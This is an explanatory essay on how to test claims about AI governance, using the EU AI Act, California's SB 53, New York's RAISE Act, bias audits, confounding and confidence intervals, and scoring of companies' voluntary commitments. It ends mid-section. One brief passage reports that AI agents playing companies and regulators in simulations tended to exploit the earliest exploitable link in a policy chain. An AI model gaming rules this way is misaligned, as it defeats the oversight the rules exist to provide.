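# Which Claims About AI Governance Can Be Tested, and How

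## What it means to test a claim about AI governance

AI governance covers the laws, official standards and company promises that influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. A governance claim is a statement that a rule, commitment or institution for AI has, or would have, a certain effect or property. For example, a legislator might argue that a reporting duty will prevent accidents, or a company might describe its published safety policy as binding. Testing such a claim means collecting data that could count against it. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI policy should rest on evidence, but people disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should wait for.

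Nobody can test the slogan "regulation makes AI safer" as it stands. "Regulation" might mean one city's ban on facial recognition or a duty to publish documents. "Safer" might mean fewer injuries from driverless cars, less discrimination in hiring, less fraud, or a smaller chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The slogan also leaves open whether the comparison is with last year, with a country that lacks the rule, or with what would have happened in the same country without it. Until these points are settled, supporters and opponents can answer any unwelcome evidence by switching to another rule or another harm.

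A narrower claim would be that New York City's rule requiring employers to audit their hiring software shrank the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants in 2024, compared with what the gap would have been without the rule. This claim specifies a rule, an outcome (the thing the rule is meant to change) and a comparison, so two people who disagree about it could agree on what would prove one of them wrong. It may still be false, and the data may be hard to get.

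### The laws and promises in question

Most examples in this field come from a few instruments. Their dates matter because no one can observe a rule's practical effects until it applies.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It places duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit. According to the European Commission, those duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a lift or a toy. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that these dates were pushed back partly because technical standards were missing.

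The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model's developer. The Commission can change the figure, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it as under review.

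California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It is mainly a disclosure rule, which requires a company or person to publish information about an AI system or its use. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the main duties of large developers are to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

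New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has to comply yet, as of December 2026. The State Senate's text of the Act also uses 10^26 operations as its threshold and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the Act, as StateScoop reported in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two.

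New York City's Local Law 144 is older and narrower. It requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about their AI conduct that no law enforces. In July 2023, seven American companies made a set of these commitments at the White House, including a promise to test models before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The RAISE Act will make some promises of this kind enforceable by penalizing large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks.

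### Four kinds of claim

Governance claims come in four kinds, and each calls for its own sort of evidence.

A descriptive claim is about what companies, officials or AI systems do. For example, the New York legislature states in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers already create, use and publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all developers give consistent and sufficient information. Given an agreed rule for what counts as a framework, anyone can check whether the companies publish them by visiting their websites. It is harder to check whether the companies use them, because that happens internally.

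A proxy claim holds that something measurable tracks something else that people care about. The central example in AI law is that training compute tracks risk. To test a proxy claim, a researcher must measure both things and check how closely they move together, and whether they still do so a few years later. The result can depend on the claim's exact wording. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, defends the modest claim that compute corresponds to performance well enough to serve as a first filter, but does not indicate precisely how harmful a model may be. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute does not *determine* capability for the most advanced models, because developers can also add capability after training, for instance by letting a model reason for longer over each question. These positions can both be right, because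 a proxy can miss some of what it stands for and still be good enough for a filter.

A causal claim is a claim that a rule changes an outcome. The RAISE Act's findings also include a causal claim that mandatory, standardised disclosure is necessary to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Counting published documents cannot settle whether it is necessary, because that depends on what companies would publish without the law.

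A normative claim is a judgment that a rule is right, fair or worth its drawbacks. For example, the RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Data can show how many incidents would fall above or below the fifty-person threshold, but where that threshold ought to be depends on what people value. Normative claims often rest on factual ones, though. Someone who calls a law unjust because it drives small companies out of business is also making a causal claim, which can be tested.

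A single sentence can mix several kinds of claim. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The attorney general's office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly tested advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Which safeguards OpenAI had in place is a descriptive question. Whether a given safeguard was necessary to protect the public is a causal question, and how much protection is adequate is a normative one.

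The most common error is to use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. A survey showing that every large developer has published a safety framework supports a descriptive claim, but it doesn't show whether publishing the frameworks made any model less dangerous.

### What would have happened anyway

Causal claims are the hardest factual claims to test because they depend on what would have happened without the rule or commitment. Suppose ten large developers operate in New York and nine of them publish a safety framework in 2027. The RAISE Act did not necessarily cause all nine to publish, since the legislature found that the major developers were publishing frameworks before the Act. If seven of the nine would have published one anyway, the Act led two more developers to publish.

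Let Y1 be the outcome with the rule and Y0 the outcome without it. The effect of the rule is Y1 − Y0. For any one company in any one year, a researcher can observe only one of these outcomes. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Every method for measuring a rule's effect estimates the unobserved outcome from other data, such as the same company's earlier record or the records of companies that the rule does not cover.

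The estimate goes wrong when the two groups differ in some other way that also affects the outcome. Statisticians call this confounding. Imagine 100 companies that sign a safety pledge and 100 that do not, and suppose the pledge has no effect. Large companies have good security teams, and 10% of them suffer a serious incident each year, compared with 30% of small companies. If 80 of the signers are large and 20 are small, they will have 8 + 6 = 14 incidents. If 20 of the non-signers are large and 80 are small, they will have 2 + 24 = 26. The signers look almost twice as safe, but the whole difference comes from company size.

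Confounding can also make a useful rule look harmful in a simple comparison of regulated and unregulated companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of the most compute-intensive models. If those models are also the most capable, and so the most attractive for misuse, regulated companies may report more incidents than unregulated ones even if the law is reducing the number of incidents.

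Chance is a separate problem. Suppose a state makes 200 customer-service chatbots pass a fraud test, while 200 comparable chatbots elsewhere face no such duty. Over the next year scammers exploit 20 of the tested chatbots (10%) and 30 of the others (15%). The difference is 5 percentage points in the rule's favour, but a few incidents more or less would have changed it. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. In this example:

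- The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 3.3 percentage points.
- The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.5 points.
- With 2,000 chatbots in each group and the same percentages, it would narrow to a fall of between 3 and 7 points.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the tested chatbots came from companies that were more careful than the rest, a larger sample would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be wrong.

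The result of the smaller chatbot study is also easy to misread. Its interval includes zero, so the study found no clear evidence that the fraud test had an effect. A newspaper might report that the test "had no effect", which is a much stronger claim. The data are consistent with a rule that does nothing and with one that prevents most of the fraud. The medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors about this mistake in 1995, and it is just as easy to make with AI rules, where samples are often small.

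The study would have given evidence of no effect if it had covered 20,000 chatbots in each group and scammers had exploited 14.9% of the tested ones and 15.0% of the others. The interval would have run from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.6. If legislators had decided beforehand that only a fall of 2 points or more would justify the cost, this result would count clearly against the rule. Sometimes there is no evidence because nobody has been able to look. Europe's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet that they reduce discrimination in hiring.

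### How a claim can fail

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out something people could in principle observe. He reasoned that no number of favourable cases can prove a general statement, while a single contrary case can refute it. The claim "The RAISE Act will encourage a culture of responsibility" fails this test because it rules out nothing in particular. A falsifiable claim would be "In 2027 every large developer will publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model", since one missing report would refute it.

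For policy purposes, a governance claim is testable when data obtainable before the decision is due could count clearly against it. This is a stricter standard than falsifiability in principle. Under the RAISE Act, for example, companies will send their incident reports to a state office, but the Act exempts those reports from public-records requests. The office will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028. A claim about how one company's incident rate changed during 2027 is falsifiable in principle, but an outside researcher may still have no way to test it.

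Popper's standard also has a known limit. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of the hypothesis and assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which, so a determined defender can always keep the hypothesis and blame an assumption.

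Governance claims carry many such assumptions. Take the claim that publishing bias audits leads employers to use fairer hiring software. To predict from it how the interview gap in New York City will change, one has to assume that employers publish the audits, that the city penalises those who do not, that somebody reads them, and that the hiring figures are good enough to reveal a change. If the gap stays the same, a supporter can reply that the law failed because nobody enforced it. For Local Law 144 this is reasonable, since researchers who searched employers' websites found few of the required audits. But supporters can say the same of almost any law that disappoints, and if they always accept this explanation, no evidence can count against the claim.

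The excuse that the city did not enforce the law can itself be tested by counting inspections and fines. Even if the excuse is true, the law as this city enforced it failed to narrow the gap, and the claim still open is that the same law would narrow the gap if properly enforced. That claim implies a new prediction, that the gap shrank among employers the city did inspect. Popper accepted revisions of this kind only where they exposed a theory to new tests. Writing down the assumptions beforehand helps a lot. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could fine anyone, so researchers studying that first year should say, before they see the results, that they are studying duties without penalties.

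Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the narrower coverage a mistake. Opponents of regulation can say that the hack happened despite California's AI safety law, while Wiener's side can say that the state had passed the wrong law. The hack counts against the claim that SB 53 covers the incidents that matter most. It does not test whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack, because SB 1047 never took effect. To make progress on that question, someone would have to identify a specific duty in SB 1047 and show from the record of the incident that a company carrying it out would have stopped the hack.

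## How to restate a claim so that it can fail, and how to sort it

A slogan about AI governance becomes testable once someone has settled seven points, which are easiest to take in this order because each choice narrows the options for the next.

1. Name the unit, meaning the company, model, city or country that the claim is about. The unit determines how many cases there are. The European Union is one case, while its member states are 27.
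2. Name the measure, meaning the exact law, commitment or institution, and the date from which it should have an effect. Companies may react when officials propose a law, when legislators pass it or when it starts to apply.
3. Name the comparison, meaning the companies, places or years that show what would have happened without the measure.
4. Name the outcome and the figures that will stand for it.
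5. Fix the time window, with a first and a last date.
6. State the smallest effect that would matter, given what the measure costs.
7. State the result that would make the claimant give the claim up.

Choosing the smallest effect that matters helps to define the result that would settle the argument, as the 2-point fall did in the chatbot example. A critic who says that a law cuts a country's AI patents by at least 10% should drop the claim if a study's confidence interval rules out a cut that large. If people can't name any result that would change their minds, they hold the claim for reasons other than evidence, and it is cheaper to learn this before paying for a study.

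A claim that cites evidence still needs these steps. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. But a comment can cite twenty papers without specifying which outcome it means or over what period.

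### Working through "AI regulation kills innovation"

This claim is popular with European politicians and American technology executives, and researchers have tested several versions of it. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares patent applications in the EU and elsewhere around the time the AI Act was proposed. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) studies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that limits how developers can use personal data. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examines medical devices that use AI.

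The table applies the seven steps to each version. The figures in the last two rows illustrate what the two sides might agree on beforehand.

| Step | AI Act and patents (Tomić and Dragičević) | Privacy law and patents (Yoon and colleagues) | AI Act and medical devices (Graham and Nur Akcan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The EU as a whole | A country in a given year, for 48 countries | The EU market for AI-enabled devices |
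| Measure | The AI Act, from its proposal in April 2021 | The GDPR, from an announcement dated to 2011 | The AI Act, from its announcement |
| Comparison | The United States and the rest of the world | Countries with weaker privacy laws | Earlier years, and countries outside the EU |
| Outcome | AI patent applications at the European Patent Office | AI patents in US patent records | Approvals, patent filings and venture funding |
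| Time window | 2016–2020 against 2021 | 2000–2019 | Six years |
| Smallest effect that matters | 10% fewer patents than expected | 10% fewer patents than expected | 10% fewer approvals than expected |
| Claimant gives up if | The interval rules out a 10% shortfall | The interval rules out a 10% shortfall | The interval rules out a 10% shortfall |

The three versions produced different answers. Tomić and Dragičević report that AI patent applications grew by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States after the AI Act was proposed. Yoon and colleagues estimate that after the GDPR announcement, affected countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than expected from the comparison countries' record. For medical devices, Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except a set of OECD figures, in which EU and non-EU averages differed. All three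 findings could be correct, since they concern different laws and outcomes.

But none of them settles the version of the claim it tests. The patent figures for the AI Act cover only one year after the proposal, when companies did not yet have duties under the Act. The result also depends on the comparison, because patents in the rest of the world grew by 102.3%, slightly faster than in the EU.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of countries whose AI patenting had followed the EU's before 2021. The real EU was 3.8 percentage points above it. To check whether chance could explain such a gap, they repeated the exercise for each of eleven other countries, where the Act should have had no direct effect. The EU ranked seventh of the twelve, which gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583. With twelve cases the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so this test could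 not have met the usual 5% standard however far European AI patenting had fallen.

Whether the GDPR estimate supports the claim depends heavily on the threshold. Someone who had said that a 5% loss would matter could count 10.8% as support, but someone who had said that "kills" means a loss of at least half would have to give up the claim. The date is also open to dispute. The GDPR did not apply until 2018, but Yoon and colleagues chose 2011 because they expect inventors to react to news of a law. They report that the effect also appears with 2016 or 2018.

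Measuring other outcomes gives more versions of the claim. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' monthly deals with European start-ups fell from about 80 to 50 between 2014 and 2020, while their deals at home rose from about 200 to 350. But European investors cut back on American start-ups as well as European ones, which a European privacy law does not obviously explain. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, measure the direction of innovation separately from its amount. They found that patent applicants exposed to the GDPR moved towards AI methods that need less data, and that the law appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall.

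People who hold the opposite view can also choose a favourable version. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites evidence from Britain that financial technology firms in a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for trying out products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15% more funding. Firms apply to join such a scheme, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a law that binds everyone. Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the economic studies of the GDPR alone and concluded that its effect on European innovation is probably negative on balance. They also found surprisingly few studies, and serious flaws in some of the best known.

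The word "fall" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a drop below the earlier level or below the level expected without the law. Tomić and Dragičević stress that patenting in the EU never declined in absolute terms after any of the laws they studied, but an absolute decline is easy to avoid in a fast-growing field. If AI patents would have risen from 100 to 200 without a law and rose only to 150 with it, the law reduced patenting by a quarter even though the count went up by half.

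### Five questions for sorting a claim

Once a claim is specific enough, five questions are sufficient to sort it. They work best when asked in this order, stopping at the first one whose answer sorts the claim.

1. Is the claim a value judgement? If yes, it is untestable in principle. Pull out any factual claims it rests on and sort each of them separately.
2. Can anyone observe the outcome? If no, the claim is untestable as worded. If people can observe a proxy for the outcome, the claim is partly testable, because the link between the proxy and the outcome remains an assumption.
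3. Does the outcome happen often enough? If no, the claim is untestable in practice. It becomes partly testable if it depends on something more frequent, such as near misses.
4. Is there an unexposed comparison? If no, a causal claim is partly testable. Researchers can check whether companies complied and whether the outcome changed, but they cannot tell whether the measure changed it.
5. Can researchers get the data before the decision is due? If no, the claim is untestable for this decision. Write down when the data will exist, and sort the claim again then.

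A claim that passes all five questions is testable. The fourth question doesn't apply to descriptive and proxy claims, because they aren't about cause and effect.

Even a company's complete records may not answer the second question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log shows that both acted within their permissions, but not whether information from the documents reached the traders, because nobody recorded where the content of the messages came from.

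*Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model lacks a hidden property. Discovering one dangerous ability would refute the claim that a model has none, but a clean result may only mean that the testers tried the wrong things. The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if what the testers saw does not support what the company asserts.

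How often an outcome must occur for a claim to be testable depends on the size of the effect. In the earlier example, 50 frauds among 400 chatbots were too few to show whether the fraud test worked.

The fourth question is the main obstacle for laws on the most advanced models. Only a few companies build them, and a developer that writes a safety framework to satisfy California will probably follow it in Texas as well. Texas is then a poor comparison because the law has affected it too, which researchers call a spillover.

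Even a good test can't inform a decision if its results come too late. Illinois's frontier-AI law requires third-party audits from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine. Legislators elsewhere who must vote on a similar duty in 2027 therefore can't test claims about what the Illinois audits achieve, though some of those claims may become testable a few years later.

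### Sixteen common claims

The table below applies the questions to common claims. In the table, "difference-in-differences" means the change in the exposed group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period. "Open weights" means trained model parameters that the developer has published, so anyone can run and alter the model.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding reason | Best available design |
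|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules make AI systems safer | Partly testable | Anyone can count documents, but severe accidents are too rare to compare | Test each step from publication to changed conduct |
| Voluntary commitments change what companies do | Partly testable | Outsiders can check public promises, but most leading companies have made them, so there is little comparison | Score each promise before and after the company made it |
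| Models above a compute threshold are riskier | Partly testable | Researchers can test for dangerous abilities but cannot observe most of the risk | Check every year how closely compute tracks the test results |
| Mandatory bias audits narrow racial gaps in hiring | Testable | Employers hire often, and most cities have no such rule | Difference-in-differences between cities |
| Labels on AI-made content reduce belief in fakes | Testable | Researchers can decide who sees a label | Randomised experiment |
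| Chip export controls slow China's AI progress | Partly testable | Chip supplies are measurable, but there is no second China without controls | Track chip supplies and the gap between Chinese and American models |
| Liability makes developers take more care | Partly testable | Lawsuits are public, but many precautions are not | Compare insurance terms and documented precautions across states after a change in the law |
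| Licensing AI developers protects incumbents | Partly testable | Market shares are visible, but there is little licensing of this kind to study | Study newcomers' market share under licensing in other industries |
| Outside evaluators find dangers that company tests miss | Testable | Both can examine the same model | Plant known flaws and compare who finds them |
| A model that passes outside evaluation has no dangerous abilities | Partly testable | A discovery would refute it, but a clean result cannot confirm it | Repeat the tests with new evaluators and stronger methods |
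| Incident reporting prevents repeat accidents | Partly testable | The duty changes how many accidents people record | Count accidents in a source that the duty does not affect, such as insurance claims |
| Human oversight catches AI errors | Testable | Errors are frequent, and researchers can plant more | Randomly assign cases with planted errors to different kinds of review |
| Open weights increase misuse | Partly testable | Researchers can measure how much a model helps, but criminals hide which model they used | Randomised trial with a harmless stand-in task |
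| Racing between labs shortens safety testing | Partly testable | Some companies publish testing times, but all the leading labs are in the race | Compare testing times before and after a rival's surprise release |
| A worldwide pause would lower the chance of catastrophe | Untestable | The catastrophe has not happened, and there is only one world | None for the whole claim; decide on explicit estimates and arguments |
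| The public deserves a say before companies release powerful models | Untestable in principle | It is a value judgement | A vote or public deliberation |

Each verdict applies only to the exact wording of the claim. "Third-party evaluation works" has no verdict because it could mean either of the two claims about outside evaluators in the table. A claim judged "testable" may still be hard to test. Testing the effect of bias audits, for example, requires hiring records that employers may refuse to share, although researchers can get around this by sending matched applications from fictitious candidates.

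Incident reports can be misleading evidence of whether a law works. Suppose 100 accidents happen in a year and companies report 20% of them, so officials count 20. A new law then prevents a fifth of the accidents and raises the reporting rate to 60%. Officials now count 48 of the remaining 80, more than double the earlier total, even though fewer accidents happened. A newspaper could easily report that the law had failed.

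The nearest evidence on licensing comes from laws that don't require a licence. Frey and colleagues found that the GDPR reinforced the dominance of established companies. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examines share prices around the time the AI Act was proposed. Firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns, which suggests that investors valued experience with EU rules. Both results fit the idea that complex rules favour firms already used to them. A licence that keeps newcomers out altogether could have a much larger effect, or a different one.

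### Splitting a partly testable claim into links

Some claims are only partly testable, such as the claim that third-party audits of advanced models prevent serious accidents. Such a claim is easier to handle when it is split into smaller claims that must all be true for it to be true. For each smaller claim, the tester writes down what would count against it and whether anyone can get that evidence.

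| Link | What would count against it | Testable? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors get the access they need | Auditors say that developers withheld models or records | Yes, by surveying auditors and reading their contracts |
| Auditors find serious flaws | They miss flaws that researchers planted | Yes, by experiment |
| Developers fix the flaws before release | The released model still has them | Yes, by testing it again |
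| The fixes prevent serious accidents | Audited models cause as many accidents as comparable unaudited ones | No: too few accidents, and too few comparable models |

The last link has the least evidence behind it and no prospect of more, so the claim as a whole is partly testable. It can still fail, because if auditors miss most planted flaws, audits cannot prevent many accidents by finding flaws. Audits might prevent some accidents in another way, for instance if developers fix their models before the auditors arrive, but that would be a separate chain with its own links.

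Rough probabilities can show where research is most useful. Suppose each of the first three links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, and the last has a 30% chance. The whole chain has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%, chance of holding. A study that confirmed one of the first three links with certainty would raise this only to 24%. Evidence that raised the last link to 60% would double it to 44%. Researchers tend to study what they can measure, so the strong links may get most of the attention.

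Writing out the links makes a chain easier to check. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) split each of 57 cases of policy failure into a chain of five links and tried to refute each link. No chain survived whole on the first pass, but 27 did after they spelled out every link. A second AI model, working without the original labels, agreed with all five links in 36 of the 57 cases.

Identifying the weakest link proved much harder. Le and colleagues tested their method on 26 reported AI incidents. Its top two guesses included the right general kind of failure in 20 cases, but it found the weak link in only about a fifth of them. One possible reason is that, in their simulations, AI agents playing companies and regulators tended to break the earliest exploitable link, while the researchers had marked the later link that finally failed. People analysing a chain can disagree for the same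 reason, so they should say whether "weakest" means the least supported link, the first to break or the one whose repair would do the most good. In the audit table, it means the least supported link.

### How sorting goes wrong

A common mistake is to replace the outcome that people care about with one that is easier to count. Patents, for example, record inventions, many of which never become products. The choice of which patents to count can even reverse a result. Tomić and Dragičević found that after the GDPR, patents in privacy technology grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. They then counted only "high-quality" patents, defined as those with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. These grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. The filter may well remove trivial patents, but it also favours international teams, which a continent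 with many small countries naturally produces.

They reported both counts, so readers can judge for themselves. Their check on a second outcome is less convincing. They argue that research spending supports the patent result, since neither fell in the EU after any of the laws. But they had judged patents by comparing growth in the EU with growth in the United States, and by that comparison the two outcomes give different results. Around the time the AI Act was proposed, research spending rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the United States. These figures cover all research, not only AI, so they do not show that the Act did harm, but they do show why the comparison in step three has to stay the same when the outcome changes.

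Sorting also fails when people reword a claim after a bad result. Someone who said that the AI Act would reduce patents may reply, once patents have risen, that the real damage was to start-ups. That may be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own seven steps, and the first claim should still be recorded as failed.

A theory can have the same flexibility from the start. Tomić and Dragičević propose that regulation suppresses innovation when governments do not pair it with industrial policy, such as subsidies, and they treat the GDPR as a case of this. The slower growth in total privacy patents fits their theory, but the faster growth in high-quality patents does not. They explain the faster growth by adding that regulation can drive out weak patents and encourage good ones. Because they could use either idea, neither result could have counted against the theory. To make it testable,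 they would have needed to say in advance which patent count would be decisive.

Calling a claim untestable when it is only untested is the error with the largest political consequences. Claims about content labels are testable even in a country where no one has run the experiment. The effect of Europe's high-risk duties on hiring is untested because the duties have not started. A simple safeguard is to require anyone who calls a claim untestable to state which of the five questions it failed.

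Both supporters and opponents of a rule can exploit this confusion. A supporter may call the rule's benefits untestable to avoid an evaluation, while an opponent may demand evidence that nobody has had a chance to collect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns about the opponent's tactic, pointing out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay rules on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. It argues that the first aim of AI regulation should therefore be to produce evidence about risks, and lists 15 regulatory goals that would help. If such a rule requires companies to keep comparable accident records, for example, claims that failed the second or fifth question may pass a few years later.

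### Published attempts to grade governance claims

Other fields have established ways of grading evidence. Public health researchers use the GRADE system to rate how far a body of evidence can be trusted. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, ties words such as "likely" to stated ranges of probability. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has no established process for reaching scientific consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, start one. Without such a process, attempts to grade claims about AI policy have so far come from individual papers, most of which grade their own claims.

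Janssen's sorting is the most detailed. He broke his argument about AI records into 33 numbered claims and labelled each by type, such as legal, empirical or normative, and by how much the argument would be weakened if the claim were false. He also graded the support for each on a scale from A, for established claims, to E, for unverified or perishable ones. Six claims received an A, sixteen a B, ten a C and one a D. For the most exposed claims, he stated what would refute them. For example, he claims that no current governance framework, by itself, produces records that can be used to answer the legal questions he studies, and a single framework that did so would refute this.

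Janssen also designed an experiment, not yet run, in which three panels of experts answer the same questions, each panel using a richer record than the last. His theory fails if the panel with bare logs and the panel with the richest records are "not distinguishable" on questions about how events relate. This wording is risky because two small panels could be hard to distinguish even if the theory were right. He plans to set the panel size with a power analysis, which calculates how many people the study needs to detect a given difference. Naming the smallest difference that matters, as in step six, would solve this problem.

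*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) also states what would refute its thesis, but less precisely. It argues that organisations using AI need their own layer of approval even when the company that built the model has safety rules. It would count against this if providers "consistently supply" complete and locally authoritative documents for their customers' decisions. The paper deserves credit for naming a contrary observation, but a critic who found nine providers doing this and three failing to could not tell whether the thesis had survived, because the paper gives no threshold for "consistently" and no time window.

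Some grading systems do not test claims. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI bills on how strongly they emphasise five goals, including national security and civil rights. They state that the scores measure emphasis and alignment, not effectiveness. A high safety score therefore would not show whether a bill made anyone safer. They also argue that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible, because somebody must choose which goals to score and how to weigh them. Their tool could help a legislator find the value judgements in a bill, and so answer the first of the five sorting questions.

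Le and colleagues come closest to grading claims against events. They rank the evidence for scoring a prediction about a policy, from strongest to weakest: observed outcomes such as votes and enforcement actions, official inquiries, credible causal studies, expert judgement, and the opinion of an AI model. Much of their own validation still relies on the weakest kind, with AI models judging other models. They have also stored 68 dated predictions about whether pending measures will pass, which they will score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

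## Do voluntary commitments bind AI companies?

People who say that a voluntary commitment "binds" an AI company can mean three things. They may only mean that the company does what it promised. They may mean that the promise made the company act differently than it otherwise would have. Or they may mean that the company will keep the promise even when breaking it would benefit the company, for instance when a rival is about to release a better model.

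| What "binds" means | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| The company keeps the promise | A record of what it promised and what it did |
| The promise changed the company's conduct | The same record from before the promise, and from similar companies that never made it |
| The promise holds when keeping it is costly | A list of the occasions when keeping it was costly, and what the company did each time |

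A promise can bind a company in the sense that the company keeps it, or in the sense that it changes what the company does, and either can happen without the other. A company that already tested every model before release can keep a promise to do so without changing anything. A company that makes the same promise and goes from testing 10% of its models to testing 80% has broken it, although the promise may have changed its conduct a lot.

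### How to score whether companies keep their promises

Most research so far has tested only whether companies keep their promises, usually by compliance scoring, which turns a promise into a list of yes-or-no questions and counts the answers. The fullest example is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

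1. Turn the promise into indicators. The White House document contains eight commitments but does not define what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators, using the document's own wording.
2. Set the evidence rule. They accepted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.
3. Score each company on each indicator. A company earned one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Sixteen companies and 30 indicators make 480 scores.
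4. Have a second coder check. Two members of the team scored all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117.

The 75.6% agreement rate includes agreement by chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. If each coder awarded points about half the time, as the final scores suggest, kappa would be (0.756 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.51. That is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb, although Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

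One indicator covers the companies' promise to set up "a robust insider threat detection program" as part of protecting their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic one point because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, indicates that it has an insider risk programme. They gave OpenAI zero because they found no evidence of one. Beside that zero they cited an article titled *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*, but under the evidence rule an outsider's article cannot earn a point.

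Anthropic scored two out of three on weight security, missing the point for limiting access to the weights. It earned one point for its security practices and was the only company to earn the point for insider threats. The scorers awarded that point for mentioning an insider-threat programme, since they could not check whether the programme was "robust".

### What the scores were

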